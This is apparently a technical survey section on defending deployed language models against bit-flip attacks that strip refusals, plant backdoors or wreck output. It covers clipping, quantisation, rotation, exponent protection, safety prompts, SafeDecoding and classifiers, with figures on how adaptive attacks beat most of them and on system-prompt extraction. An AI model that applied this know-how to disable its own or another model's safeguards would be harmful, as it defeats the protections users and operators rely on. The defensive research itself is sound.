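Clipping limits each weight separately, while a refusal depends on sums over thousands of them. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights and adds up the results. If an attacker changes k of those weights by up to R each, the sum can move by as much as

R × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_k|)

Each additional flip increases the total possible shift, and an attacker can look for weights whose effects add up. A limit tight enough to prevent this would also clip many of the model's normal weights.

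A model can lose its refusals while its weights stay within the permitted range. Safety training generally changes weights only a little, so the pre-trained model, which never learned to refuse, would probably pass nearly all the range checks set for the safety-trained model. It is unclear how few bit flips could produce a similar effect.

In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) looked for weights in Llama 2 7B that mattered more for refusals than for ordinary answers. When they set 0.19% of the model's weights to zero, it stopped refusing 53% of harmful requests, while its accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 52.2% to 51.6%. Zero normally lies within a layer's range, so clipping would not have undone these changes. But 0.19% is about 13 million weights, far too many to change with Rowhammer. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase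 as a success, so the successes could include nonsense.

Li (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, planted backdoors in quantised image models by flipping one bit in each. The average success rate was 98.9%, and the models lost no accuracy on average. A bounded change to one weight can therefore have a precise effect in a small network, though nobody has removed a language model's refusals that way.

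A tighter limit would give every weight its own range. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in the memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes the memory chips. When the controller stores a number, it finds which of several ranges the number falls into and saves a short error-correcting code for that range. When it reads the number back, it uses the code to check the range. If the range has changed, the controller recovers the original range and substitutes a typical value from it. The controller would then catch a flip that changed the weight of 0.001 to 0.256, provided the two values fell into different ranges.

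The design fits into the 2 bytes of spare storage that GPU memories already provide for every 32 bytes of data, and one version can repair two out-of-range numbers in each 32-byte block. A small Llama model kept its accuracy with random errors in up to one bit per million. But Ko and colleagues designed it for accidental errors. It does not detect changes that leave a number within its range, and an adaptive attacker would look for useful flips among those. It also needs new hardware.

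### Storing weights as small integers

Quantisation builds the limit into the number format. Developers mainly use it to save memory and speed up calculation, so for many operators the protection comes at no extra cost. In the common scheme that *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) uses, a group of weights shares one scale factor s:

s = (largest weight, ignoring its sign) / 127

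The computer stores each weight as the whole number q nearest to weight / s, where s is a scale, and multiplies q by s to recover the approximate weight. It writes q in eight bits, where the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

If the largest weight is 0.5, then s is about 0.0039. A weight of −0.11 becomes −28, and flipping its bits has these effects:

| | Stored bits | q | Weight |
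|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11100100 | −28 | −0.110 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 11100101 | −27 | −0.106 |
| Second-highest bit flipped | 10100100 | −92 | −0.362 |
| Top bit flipped | 01100100 | 100 | 0.394 |

Flipping the top bit always moves q by 128 steps. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which q goes from 85 to −43. For the weight considered here, 128 steps come to about 0.5, so it ends up at 0.39 rather than in the thousands. The error is still large for one weight, about as large as the error that remains after clipping.

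### How much quantisation helps

Coalson and colleagues attacked Vicuna 7B v1.3 in four formats. In the three floating-point formats, which used 16 or 32 bits per weight, the success rate was 89.3% to 93.1%. With 8-bit integers it was 36.5%, up from 12.0% before the attack. They suggested that more flips might raise that rate.

Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested this with up to 150 simulated flips on three newer models. They compared float16 with 8-bit integers, 4-bit integers and FP8, a floating-point format with only eight bits, four of them for the exponent. The success rates come from the HarmBench classifier:

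| Model | Format | No flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 150 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | float16 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| | FP8 | 14.5% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 57.2% |
| | 8-bit integer | 17.6% | 51.6% | 71.1% | 86.2% |
| | 4-bit integer | 16.4% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | float16 | 4.4% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 93.1% |
| | FP8 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| | 8-bit integer | 5.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 74.2% |
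| | 4-bit integer | 6.3% | 41.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | float16 | 5.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.8% |
| | FP8 | 5.0% | 17.0% | 25.2% | 66.7% |
| | 8-bit integer | 5.7% | 32.1% | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| | 4-bit integer | 8.2% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

The attack still worked against 8-bit integer weights, but it needed more flips. It passed 70% within 20 flips on every float16 model. On the 8-bit versions, it did so within 50 flips on Llama 3.2, 75 on Phi-4-mini and 150 on Llama 3, or roughly two to eight times as many. Needing more flips is a serious obstacle on a GPU with ten weak cells, but much less of one on memory where *GPUThor* produces over 100,000 flips per gigabyte.

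Going down to four bits removed most of the benefit, probably because flipping the top bit still causes a large jump, and one bit in four is now a top bit, compared with one in eight. The largest positive number in a 4-bit format is 7, and flipping the top bit moves a weight by 8 steps. If the largest weight is 0.5, the jump is 0.57, slightly more than in the 8-bit format.

Storing weights as smaller integers did not help against other attacks either. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) reports no clear relationship between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed to ruin an image classifier. Fewer than 20 flips were usually enough with 4, 6 or 8 bits per weight. The attack in *Invisible Hands* needed up to 16 flips to spoil the text of 8-bit language models, and as few as one for 4-bit models.

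FP8 held up best, which is surprising for a format with exponent bits. Part of the reason is probably the scale factor, which normally maps the largest weight in a group to the top of the format's range, so no flip can make a weight much larger than the group's largest. Flips in FP8 also mostly multiply a weight, so small weights stay fairly small. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, one flip can change a weight of 0.01 to about 0.16 at most, while flipping the top bit in the 8-bit integer format would change it to −0.49.

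These results probably overstate how well FP8 protects a model. Zahran and colleagues got higher final success rates when they searched more thoroughly, so some of the resistance may reflect the limits of the search. They did not measure ordinary accuracy, so it is unclear how well the models still worked after 150 flips. The choice of classifier also mattered. For Llama 3 8B in FP8 with no flips, the HarmBench classifier labelled 3.8% of the answers harmful, and another classifier labelled 59.7% harmful.

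Quantising a model does not reliably undo an earlier attack. When Zahran and colleagues jailbroke two float16 models and then converted them to the 8-bit formats, the attack success rates changed by less than three percentage points. Converting the models to 4-bit integers lowered the rates from 84.9% to 39.6% and from 86.8% to 62.3%. Operators should therefore quantise from a trusted copy of the weights, not one that has been in shared memory.

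The most extreme form of quantisation is binarisation, which stores only the sign of each weight, so a flip can only reverse that sign. Abumandour and colleagues cite a small image network in which binarisation raised the average number of flips needed to destroy accuracy from 28 to 541. Rounding each weight of a finished language model to one bit would lose too much information, so binarisation requires retraining. Even then, some numbers would have to stay at high precision, because binarising them would reduce accuracy too much.

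### Scale factors and other high-precision numbers

Ordinary quantised models also keep some high-precision numbers, including the scale factors. In the worked example, s is about 0.0039. If s is stored in float16 and its top exponent bit flips, s becomes 65,536 times larger, and so does every weight in the group. The weight of −0.11 becomes about −7,200, the kind of jump that quantisation was supposed to prevent. Flipping a lower exponent bit could have a subtler effect, doubling or halving every weight in the group.

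*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes scale factors as a separate point of attack that existing protection for critical bits does not adequately cover. In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) exploited them to plant backdoors in vision transformers, which are image models similar in design to language models. With 50 flips, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on all five designs they tested, and it needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove a language model's refusals this way. Rescaling a whole group of weights might be too crude for that, or it might take fewer flips than changing weights one by one.

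Abumandour and colleagues attacked two other kinds of high-precision number: biases, which a layer adds to its results, and normalisation weights, which rescale activations between layers. In the four language models they tested, high-precision numbers made up less than 0.04% of the stored bits, so random flips almost always miss them. Up to 64 random flips reduced a model to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. When the researchers confined the flips to biases and normalisation weights, the success rate rose to at least 81.5%, and the typical successful run needed no more than 24 flips. They didn't have to know the model's weights or hit particular bits. The attack worked equally well on 6-bit and 4-bit versions of one model, and succeeded on a real desktop computer whose memory had a built-in Rowhammer countermeasure.

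This attack wrecks the model, which an operator would notice. Normalisation weights may be less useful for a jailbreak, since Coalson and colleagues' search never selected any in early trials on float16 models. Still, Zahran and colleagues flipped only the quantised weights themselves, so their figures could overstate how well a quantised model resists an attacker who can also reach its scale factors. These numbers take up so little memory that an operator could feasibly guard them closely, but most defences against bit flips protect only the ordinary weights, according to Abumandour and colleagues.

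## Spreading out or selectively protecting sensitive weights

A limit on the size of weights applies to all of them equally, but the same change can be harmless in one weight and do severe damage in another. The damage also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, and a few activations are far larger than the rest. A defender can spread those large activations over many weights, so that no single weight matters much. Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to find the bits that matter most and protect only those.

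### Why one flip can do so much damage

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers. For each token, a linear layer receives a row of activations x₁, x₂, … and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Each position in the row is a channel. If a flip changes the weight w₁ by δ, the output changes by x₁δ, so the error is multiplied by the activation x₁.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen examined a layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, where one activation channel reaches about 6 while the channels around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A bit flip that changes a weight by 0.5 would shift the output by 0.1 if that weight multiplies an activation of 0.2, but by 3 if the activation is 6.

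Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, from outlier channels, which are large at many tokens. They counted a channel as an outlier if its values exceeded 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers, in over 90 of 100 sample texts. By this definition, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier channels and Llama 2 13B has 25, and none of them contains a massive activation. An outlier channel is probably the more useful target for an attacker, because flipping a bit in a weight that feeds it disturbs the output at many tokens.

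*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large activations also stay in a few fixed channels. A defender can therefore find these channels by running sample texts through the model, but an attacker can do the same.

Their size varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Training seems to explain part of the difference. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), one team avoided the usual outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. That might prevent the multiplier from forming, but only for developers training a model from scratch.

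Liu and Chen started with random errors. In each of 500 trials on an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, they gave every weight bit a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, then measured the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. Perplexity hardly changed in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

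They then traced some of these collapses to individual bits. In Llama 2 7B, a single flip raised perplexity from about 5 to about 22,000. They confirmed one such flip in each of three models, and each time the damaged weight multiplied the most active or second most active of the hundreds or thousands of channels in its layer. These three cases are consistent with the arithmetic, but they can't establish that every one-bit failure needs an outlier, because the researchers picked them from models that had collapsed.

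### Rotating activations and weights

A rotation rewrites a layer so that no single weight receives a whole outlier. In matrix form the layer computes Y = XW, where X holds the activations, with one row per token, and W holds the weights. Let Q be a matrix for which QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a row of numbers by such a matrix rotates or reflects it without changing its length. Inserting QQᵀ into the layer changes nothing:

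Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The operator calculates QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, software multiplies the activations by Q before they reach the stored weights. The outputs are unchanged, apart from rounding.

With two channels, a suitable Q turns the activations (a, b) into

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

An outlier next to a silent channel, (a, 0), becomes (a/√2, a/√2). The two stored weights become (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, and the layer's output is

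(a/√2) × (w₁ + w₂)/√2 + (a/√2) × (w₁ − w₂)/√2 = a × w₁

which is what the original layer would have produced. But if a flip now changes the first stored weight by δ, the error is aδ/√2 and no longer aδ. Each further doubling of the number of channels divides the activation by √2 again, so spreading it over n channels leaves a/√n on each. Over 4,096 channels, an activation of 6 shrinks to about 0.09.

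The rotation also makes some harmless flips harmful. Before the rotation, the second weight multiplied zero, so a flip there had no effect, but afterwards the same flip causes an error of aδ/√2. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so it evens out the sensitivity of the weights without lowering it on average, leaving the attacker with fewer highly sensitive weights to target but many more moderately sensitive ones.

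An attacker who wants the original effect, a change of δ in w₁ alone, now has to change both stored weights by δ/√2. With 4,096 channels, the attacker has to change around 4,096 stored weights.

The idea comes from quantisation, where a single huge activation makes the rounding steps too coarse for all the others that share its scale factor, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) explains. QuaRot (2024) rotates models to avoid this problem, and was not designed with attackers in mind.

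Liu and Chen adapted rotation to defend against bit flips by giving the most active channels the most mixing. They run 128 sample texts through the model and sort the channels by their largest activation. Software then mixes the channels in pairs, then in groups of four, eight and so on, leaving the quieter channels out of some rounds to save time. The sorting was essential. After 100 flips, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B was 5.3 with sorting, but about 181,000 when they assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random.

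### How well rotation prevents collapse

Liu and Chen attacked eight models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, all with 8-bit weights. The attacker chose up to 100 bit flips, one at a time, to do as much damage as possible, and ran a new search on each defended model instead of reusing the flips chosen for the undefended one.

Researchers have compared rotation with FaR (Forget and Rewire), which shares the work of important connections with ones the model hardly uses, and with RADAR, which checks the weights while the model runs.

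| Defence | Flips needed to push perplexity above 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 46 or fewer on every model |
| RADAR | 100 or fewer on every model |
| QuaRot | 40, 43 and 80 on the three smallest models; more than 100 on the other five |
| Rotated Robustness | 79, more than 100 and 99 on the three smallest; more than 100 on the other five |

Either kind of rotation protected the larger models for the whole test. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5 7B with the new method still scored 71.5% on four MMLU subjects, close to its score before the attack. The new method beat QuaRot only on models with fewer than a billion parameters, so an operator who already uses QuaRot for quantisation may have most of the benefit.

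Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the defence completely and wants to recreate one of the three one-bit failures. The attacker needed 1,906 bit changes on OPT-125M, 6,133 on Qwen2.5 7B and 12,197 on Llama 2 7B. QuaRot did as well or better, requiring 2,714, 12,341 and 12,264 changes on the same models. FaR required at most 6 changes, and RADAR at most 2.

Reproducing one particular error takes those thousands of bit flips, but an attacker doesn't need to reproduce it. On OPT-125M, recreating the old failure needed 1,906 flips, while the ordinary search found a new way to push the rotated model's perplexity above 100 with 79. Liu and Chen say that the figures are not a lower bound on what an attack needs.

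The cost is modest. Liu and Chen measured it on an H200, a data-centre GPU, separately for prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, and decode, in which it produces tokens one at a time:

| Model | FaR, prefill / decode | QuaRot, prefill / decode | Rotated Robustness, prefill / decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | +148.5% / +51.3% | +68.2% / +15.1% | +14.1% / +9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +333.7% / +92.2% | +13.9% / +7.1% | +9.4% / +0.5% |
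| Qwen2.5 7B | +433.6% / +117.8% | +22.7% / +5.6% | +6.1% / +4.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | +759.1% / +220.7% | +15.3% / +4.1% | +5.2% / +4.1% |

The extra storage was below 0.6%. The figures for FaR come from Liu and Chen's own GPU implementation, and a better one might be faster. FaR's designers had tried the method only on much smaller models.

### Why this says little about jailbreaks

These experiments measured collapse, whereas a bit-flip jailbreak is meant to leave the model's ordinary text unchanged. A rotated model that no longer refused any request after 20 flips but otherwise worked normally would be counted as having survived the flips.

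Rotation could still make a jailbreak harder, because an attacker searching for one also looks for flips with large effects, and rotation removes the largest effects. But the attacker already rejects flips that do too much damage to ordinary answers, so rotation removes some targets the attacker would not have used. To settle the question, researchers would have to run a jailbreak search on rotated weights and count the flips needed, and nobody has published such a test.

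How well rotation works also depends on the number format. In the 8-bit models that Liu and Chen tested, no flip can make a weight much larger than the largest one that shares its scale factor. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a weight by 65,536. Rotation that spreads an outlier over 4,096 channels divides the activation by only 64, so it probably would not contain the jump on its own.

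The defence also leaves some of the model unprotected. Liu and Chen let the attacker flip bits only in the 8-bit weights of linear layers, which excludes the normalisation weights, the scale factors and the embeddings that turn each token into its first activations. They note that the rotation cannot simply be extended to normalisation weights, because these rescale each channel separately and rotating the channels first would change the result. The biases and normalisation weights that Abumandour and colleagues targeted would therefore remain open to attack. Liu and Chen also assumed that the attacker could not alter the rotation's data, which records the order, mixing and sign of each channel.

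### Where the most useful bits are

Rotation changes how the model handles every linear layer. If only a small share of the bits were useful to an attacker, an operator could guard just those bits, for instance by keeping a protected copy of them.

The flips in *PRISONBREAK* cluster in two exponent bits. Across the ten models that Coalson and colleagues jailbroke, 31.5% of the chosen flips were in a weight's top exponent bit and 64% were in the next one down. These two positions make up an eighth of a float16 model's bits.

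The chosen flips are also concentrated in certain layers. In a model's attention layers, query and key weights determine which earlier tokens count, and value weights determine what information passes on from them. The layers that hold the value weights, called value projections, received 28.5% of the chosen flips. In Llama 2 7B, they hold about 8% of the weights but supplied 25% to 35% of the top candidates. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the attack mostly changes how the model responds to a harmful request, and has less effect on whether it recognises one.

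The flips cluster much more strongly by bit position than by layer. Protecting only the value projections would miss more than 70% of the flips the attack used. Protecting the top two exponent bits of every weight would cover nearly all of them, but in a 7-billion-parameter model that means protecting 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes.

### Fixing the top exponent bit at zero

The defender doesn't need a copy for one of those two positions. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, present FlipGuard, which relies on the top exponent bit being 0 in every weight smaller than 2. In their fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, only 1,445 of 124 million weights were larger. FlipGuard clips those weights during fine-tuning and then forces the bit to 0 in every weight when the model runs. This corrects an attacker's flip without having to detect it, but the software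 must repeat the correction every time it reads the weight because the flipped bit stays in memory.

FlipGuard also fine-tunes the model to tolerate errors. At each step it flips random bits in a copy of the weights and adjusts the model so that the damaged copy gives nearly the same outputs as the intact one. With an efficient form of fine-tuning, this took 22% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning.

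Chen and colleagues tested the two parts on GPT-2 with a task that asks whether a film review is positive. The model scored 92.7% without errors. They then flipped a random bit in a given share of its numbers:

| Defence | 0.1% of numbers | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 75.6% | 66.3% | 60.8% |
| Error-tolerant fine-tuning | 82.4% | 77.3% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Exponent protection | 84.3% | 78.3% | 74.2% | 71.6% |
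| Both | 85.9% | 80.6% | 76.6% | 74.1% |

At the 1% rate, exponent protection recovered less than 3 of the 17 points lost to the errors. That is surprisingly little, because the same researchers found that flips in the top exponent bit did by far the most damage and that flips in lower positions had little effect. The score without a defence is also hard to explain. If every bit were equally likely to flip, tens of thousands of GPT-2's weights would have become enormous, and the model should not have been able to classify reviews at all. The results may depend on how the researchers injected the errors.

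Comparisons between parts of the model may be more reliable than the scores. When Chen and colleagues flipped 1,000 random bits in one part of GPT-2 at a time, the embeddings and normalisation weights were the most sensitive. Liu and Chen's rotation leaves out both of these parts. When Chen and colleagues flipped bits in 1% of each part's numbers, the normalisation weights looked the safest because there are so few of them. The first comparison is the relevant one for an attacker with a fixed number of flips.

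None of these experiments involved an attacker or measured refusals. Against *PRISONBREAK*, exponent protection would undo the 31.5% of flips in the top exponent bit but leave the 64% in the next one. The same method doesn't work for that next bit because its correct value varies between weights. In float16, it is 0 for weights with magnitudes below about 0.008 and 1 for those between about 0.008 and 2, so the software would need a record of the bit's correct value for each weight.

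### Blocking a list of bits

The defence with the least overhead would protect only the bits that a known attack flips. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this against their own attack, Flip-Agent. The attack targets agents, programs in which a language model uses outside tools to carry out a task in several steps. With up to 50 flips, it makes a shopping agent recommend the attacker's chosen brand whenever the request contains a certain word, such as "sneakers".

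Wang and colleagues assumed an unrealistically strong defender, who knew everything about the attack and had a perfect list of its most important bits. They then barred the attack from flipping the top 50, 75 or 100 bits on that list. On six models with 8-bit weights, the attack succeeded 92.6% to 99.2% of the time without a defence and 90.5% to 95.2% of the time with 100 bits blocked. No model's rate fell by more than 5 points. They reported only success rates for this test, so the bits the attack flipped instead may have done more harm to the agent's other answers.

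Guo and colleagues protected a much larger target in their tests of TFL, the attack that plants false answers. Their attack usually needs only the output layer, which turns the last activations into a score for every possible token. They put that whole layer of Qwen3 8B out of reach and searched the rest of the model:

| Weight format | Protected part | Flips needed | Reading | Mathematics | Trivia |
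|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | None | 3 | 71 | 85 | 52 |
| 8-bit integer | Output layer | 17 | 73 | 77 | 59 |
| bfloat16 | None | 4 | 74 | 85 | 49 |
| bfloat16 | Output layer | 5 | 48 | 65 | 50 |

The last three columns give the model's scores on ordinary tests after the attack, out of 100. The attack succeeded every time, but with 8-bit weights the protection made it need almost six times as many flips. In bfloat16 it needed only one more flip, but the model scored 26 points lower in reading and 20 lower in mathematics than after the unprotected attack, so an operator would be more likely to notice. The protection might affect a jailbreak differently, since a jailbreak has to change the answers to a whole class of requests, while TFL changed the answers to two questions.

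### Why the attacker finds substitutes

As with weight clipping, an attacker can reach the same result by changing different weights, because their effects add up. For a small change δᵢ to each weight, the total effect on the attacker's goal is roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

where gᵢ measures how strongly the goal depends on weight i. Any set of flips that makes this total large enough will do. If the hundred best flips disappear from a model with billions of weights, the next hundred are probably almost as good.

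The list of critical bits also changes during the attack. Coalson and colleagues found that two flips that each helped on their own might not help together, because the first changes how the model responds to the second, so their search re-ranks the candidates after every flip. A list therefore describes only one sequence of flips, and an attacker who finds a bit protected can use a different sequence from the start.

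The attack on the A6000 GPU worked even though the GPU's two usable memory cells could flip only the top exponent bit. The hardware in effect blocked every other bit position, including the one that supplied 64% of the flips in simulation, yet the average number of flips rose only from 18 in simulation to 22 on the GPU.

### When guarding a whole class works better

Protecting a class of bits, such as the top exponent bit of every weight, can be more effective than protecting a list of specific bits, because it prevents one kind of change throughout the model. How much this limits the attacker depends on what other kinds of change are still possible.

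On that A6000 GPU, only exponent flips remained, so protecting the exponents would have undone every flip in the attack. This simple measure could greatly help an operator whose memory has few weak cells, but Coalson and colleagues did not test it.

An attacker with more weak cells can use other flips. For example, the adaptive attack on weight clipping succeeded with flips that kept each weight within its layer's original range. If all of a layer's weights are smaller than 2, such flips leave the top exponent bit at 0, so they should also get past exponent protection. Guo and colleagues also restricted TFL to flips within the normal range, because extreme values tended to crash the model.

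Guarding the top two exponent bits together would be a stronger test. Any remaining exponent flip in float16 could then change a weight by at most a factor of 16. The attacker would have to rely on sign changes or use more flips, though no published experiment shows how many more. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the operator would also have to store and check 1.75 gigabytes of protected bits, which removes much of the appeal of a selective guard.

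Normalisation weights and scale factors suit selective protection better, because keeping a protected copy of all of them would take little memory and leave the attacker no unprotected ones to target instead. Rotation cannot protect these numbers, so the two defences could work together. The attacker could still search the rotated weights, and it is unknown how many flips a jailbreak would need there.

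## Safety prompts, guided decoding and separate output filters

An operator can also assume that some flips will succeed and try to stop the altered model from giving harmful answers. Software can inspect each request, add instructions to it, steer the model's choice of tokens, or check the answer before the user sees it. Researchers developed all of these defences to counter prompt jailbreaks.

### Filters that look for suspicious prompts

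Some input filters check for signs that an attacker has manipulated the text. A perplexity filter, for example, rejects any request that is too hard for a language model to predict, such as one ending in random characters. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, tested such a filter on Vicuna 7B. It cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds odd strings to a request, from 100% to 0%. The rate for harmful requests in plain words stayed at 8%, because they contain no odd text for the filter to detect.

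Paraphrasing requests doesn't help either, because after a bit-flip jailbreak the attacker can ask for harmful content in plain words, and a paraphrase keeps the meaning. In the same tests, automatic paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate to 20% by disrupting its adversarial wording, but the rate for plain requests rose from 8% to 14%. Catching a plain request takes a trained classifier that can identify harmful subjects.

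### Intention Analysis

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that consists only of instructions. The model first states the essential intention behind a request, considering safety, ethics and the law. It then answers with that statement in its context, under an instruction to follow its safety policy. Many prompt jailbreaks hide a harmful question in a story or a role-play, and a model is more likely to refuse the question after stating it openly. A shorter version asks for both steps in a single prompt.

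Against five kinds of prompt attack, the two-step version cut the average success rate on Vicuna 7B from 79.0% to 2.9%. It needs no training, but the extra text increased the time per answer from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds on Vicuna 7B and from 16.0 to 19.5 seconds on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the seven models Zhang and colleagues measured. The effect on everyday instructions varied more. Llama 3 8B's win rate against a reference model fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, while Vicuna 13B's rose slightly.

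The method depends on the model following the added instructions. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that the method does badly against complex prompts that tell the model to disregard earlier text. Bit flips create a more fundamental problem, because the model also uses the altered weights for the analysis. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the flips leave a model's ability to recognise harmful requests mostly intact. If so, an altered model could accurately describe a harmful purpose and still help with it.

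### SafeDecoding

Xu and colleagues intervene in the choice of tokens. The operator first makes a helper model by training a copy of the main model on refusals of 36 harmful requests. When a user sends a request, both models calculate probabilities for the first token of the answer. Software takes the tokens that both models rank highly and gives each of them a score:

score = p + α × (p′ − p)

Here p is the token's probability in the main model, p′ is its probability in the helper, and α sets the strength of the correction. Xu and colleagues used α = 3. Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.05. The helper gives them 0.10 and 0.80. "Sure" then scores −1.50 and "I" scores 2.30, so the answer begins with "I". The software repeats this for the second token, and then the main model writes the rest alone.

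The method adds little computing time because it corrects only two tokens. It increased the time per token by 3% on Llama 2 7B and 7% on Vicuna 7B, and lowered their conversation scores by 5% and 1%, respectively. On Vicuna, it kept the success rates of six prompt attacks between 0% and 9%.

However, a model that begins by refusing may still comply later in the same answer, as happened in 31 of 250 responses. This matters more when the attacker can alter the weights, because the altered model generates everything after the second token.

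### How both defences did against bit flips

Coalson and colleagues tested SafeDecoding and the one-prompt version of Intention Analysis on three models. They first applied the flips they had chosen for the undefended models, then searched again with each defence in place:

| Model | Before attack | Attack, no defence | Intention Analysis | Intention Analysis, adaptive attack | SafeDecoding | SafeDecoding, adaptive attack |
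|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 18.2% | 93.1% | 15.7% | 90.6% | 40.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 73.0% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 86.8% | 7.6% | 91.2% | 11.3% | 81.8% |
| Average | 8.6% | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% | 41.5% | 86.0% |

With Intention Analysis in place, the original flips did not raise the success rate above that of unattacked models. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the changed prompt, which shifts the model's outputs so much that flips chosen without it stop working. The reasoning about intent may therefore have contributed little. They do not report a comparison with an unrelated instruction of the same length, which would have been useful. The adaptive attack brought the average success rate back to within a fraction of a percentage point of the undefended rate. Recovery was less complete against weight clipping, where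 an adaptive attacker reached 70.2%.

SafeDecoding gave very uneven protection, with attack success rates from 11.3% on Llama 3 to 73.0% on Llama 2. Coalson and colleagues attribute the difference to how robust each helper is. The correction depends on p′ − p, so it disappears if the helper gives the same probabilities as the main model. Flips also often transfer between closely related models, and a helper is very closely related to the model it protects. The training method that Xu and colleagues used normally keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, so if the software stores only one copy of the shared weights, a single flip in that copy affects both models. A model's ordinary refusals don't reliably predict how well its helper will resist an attack, since Llama 2 refused almost everything before the attack but had the highest success rate after it.

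The adaptive attacker targeted the helpers and raised the average success rate to 86.0%. Coalson and colleagues report only success rates for these tests, so either defence may still have forced the attacker to flip more bits or do more damage to ordinary answers.

### Secret or changing prompts

Intention Analysis uses the same public wording for every request, so an attacker can include it in the offline search and choose bit flips that work despite it. The same applies to any fixed safety prompt that the attacker knows.

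An operator could keep the wording of a safety prompt secret, though nobody seems to have tested this against bit flips. Secrecy might help, because the original flips failed when Coalson and colleagues added a prompt that the search had not included. The operator would also have some choice of wording, since Zhang and colleagues tried two other versions of their instructions and both still worked against prompt attacks.

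An attacker who doesn't know the exact wording of a safety prompt can still guess its general form and look for flips that work with many versions of it. The flips in *PRISONBREAK* also work on harmful requests that weren't used in the search, so they don't depend on one exact text. It may take more flips to work with an unknown safety prompt, and an experiment could measure how many by choosing flips on one set of wordings and testing them on another.

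It is also hard to keep a prompt secret. Users have often persuaded chatbots to reveal their system prompts, the instructions that a service adds to every conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its own system prompts and does not consider their disclosure a security risk. An operator who relied on a secret prompt would have to protect it more like a password, even though the attacked model may no longer refuse to repeat it.

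Changing the safety prompt's wording for every request could be worse than keeping one secret version. If a set of flips works with one wording in ten, a single secret wording has a nine-in-ten chance of blocking it for good. If the wording is random each time, the attacker can repeat the request and succeed after about ten attempts on average. Random changes would help more if the service also detected and blocked repeated requests.

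Xu and colleagues suggest choosing SafeDecoding's α and the number of corrected tokens at random. This could disrupt a prompt attack that depends on the exact settings, but it would do little against bit flips that make the helper model agree with the main model, because the correction is then zero for every α and every token.

### A separate classifier

A safety classifier is a second model, usually smaller than the main one, that labels text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one that reads requests and one that reads answers. Its developers wrote rules about what to allow and block, then trained both classifiers on examples generated from those rules. The answer classifier checks the text while the main model is still writing, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

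Bit flips in the main model don't change the classifier's weights, so it classifies any harmful answer the altered model writes just as it would have before the attack. Plain wording gets past a perplexity filter, but it makes the classifier's task easier, because a direct question followed by a direct answer is the easiest kind of exchange to classify. To get past the classifier, the attacker has to disguise the exchange or corrupt the classifier as well.

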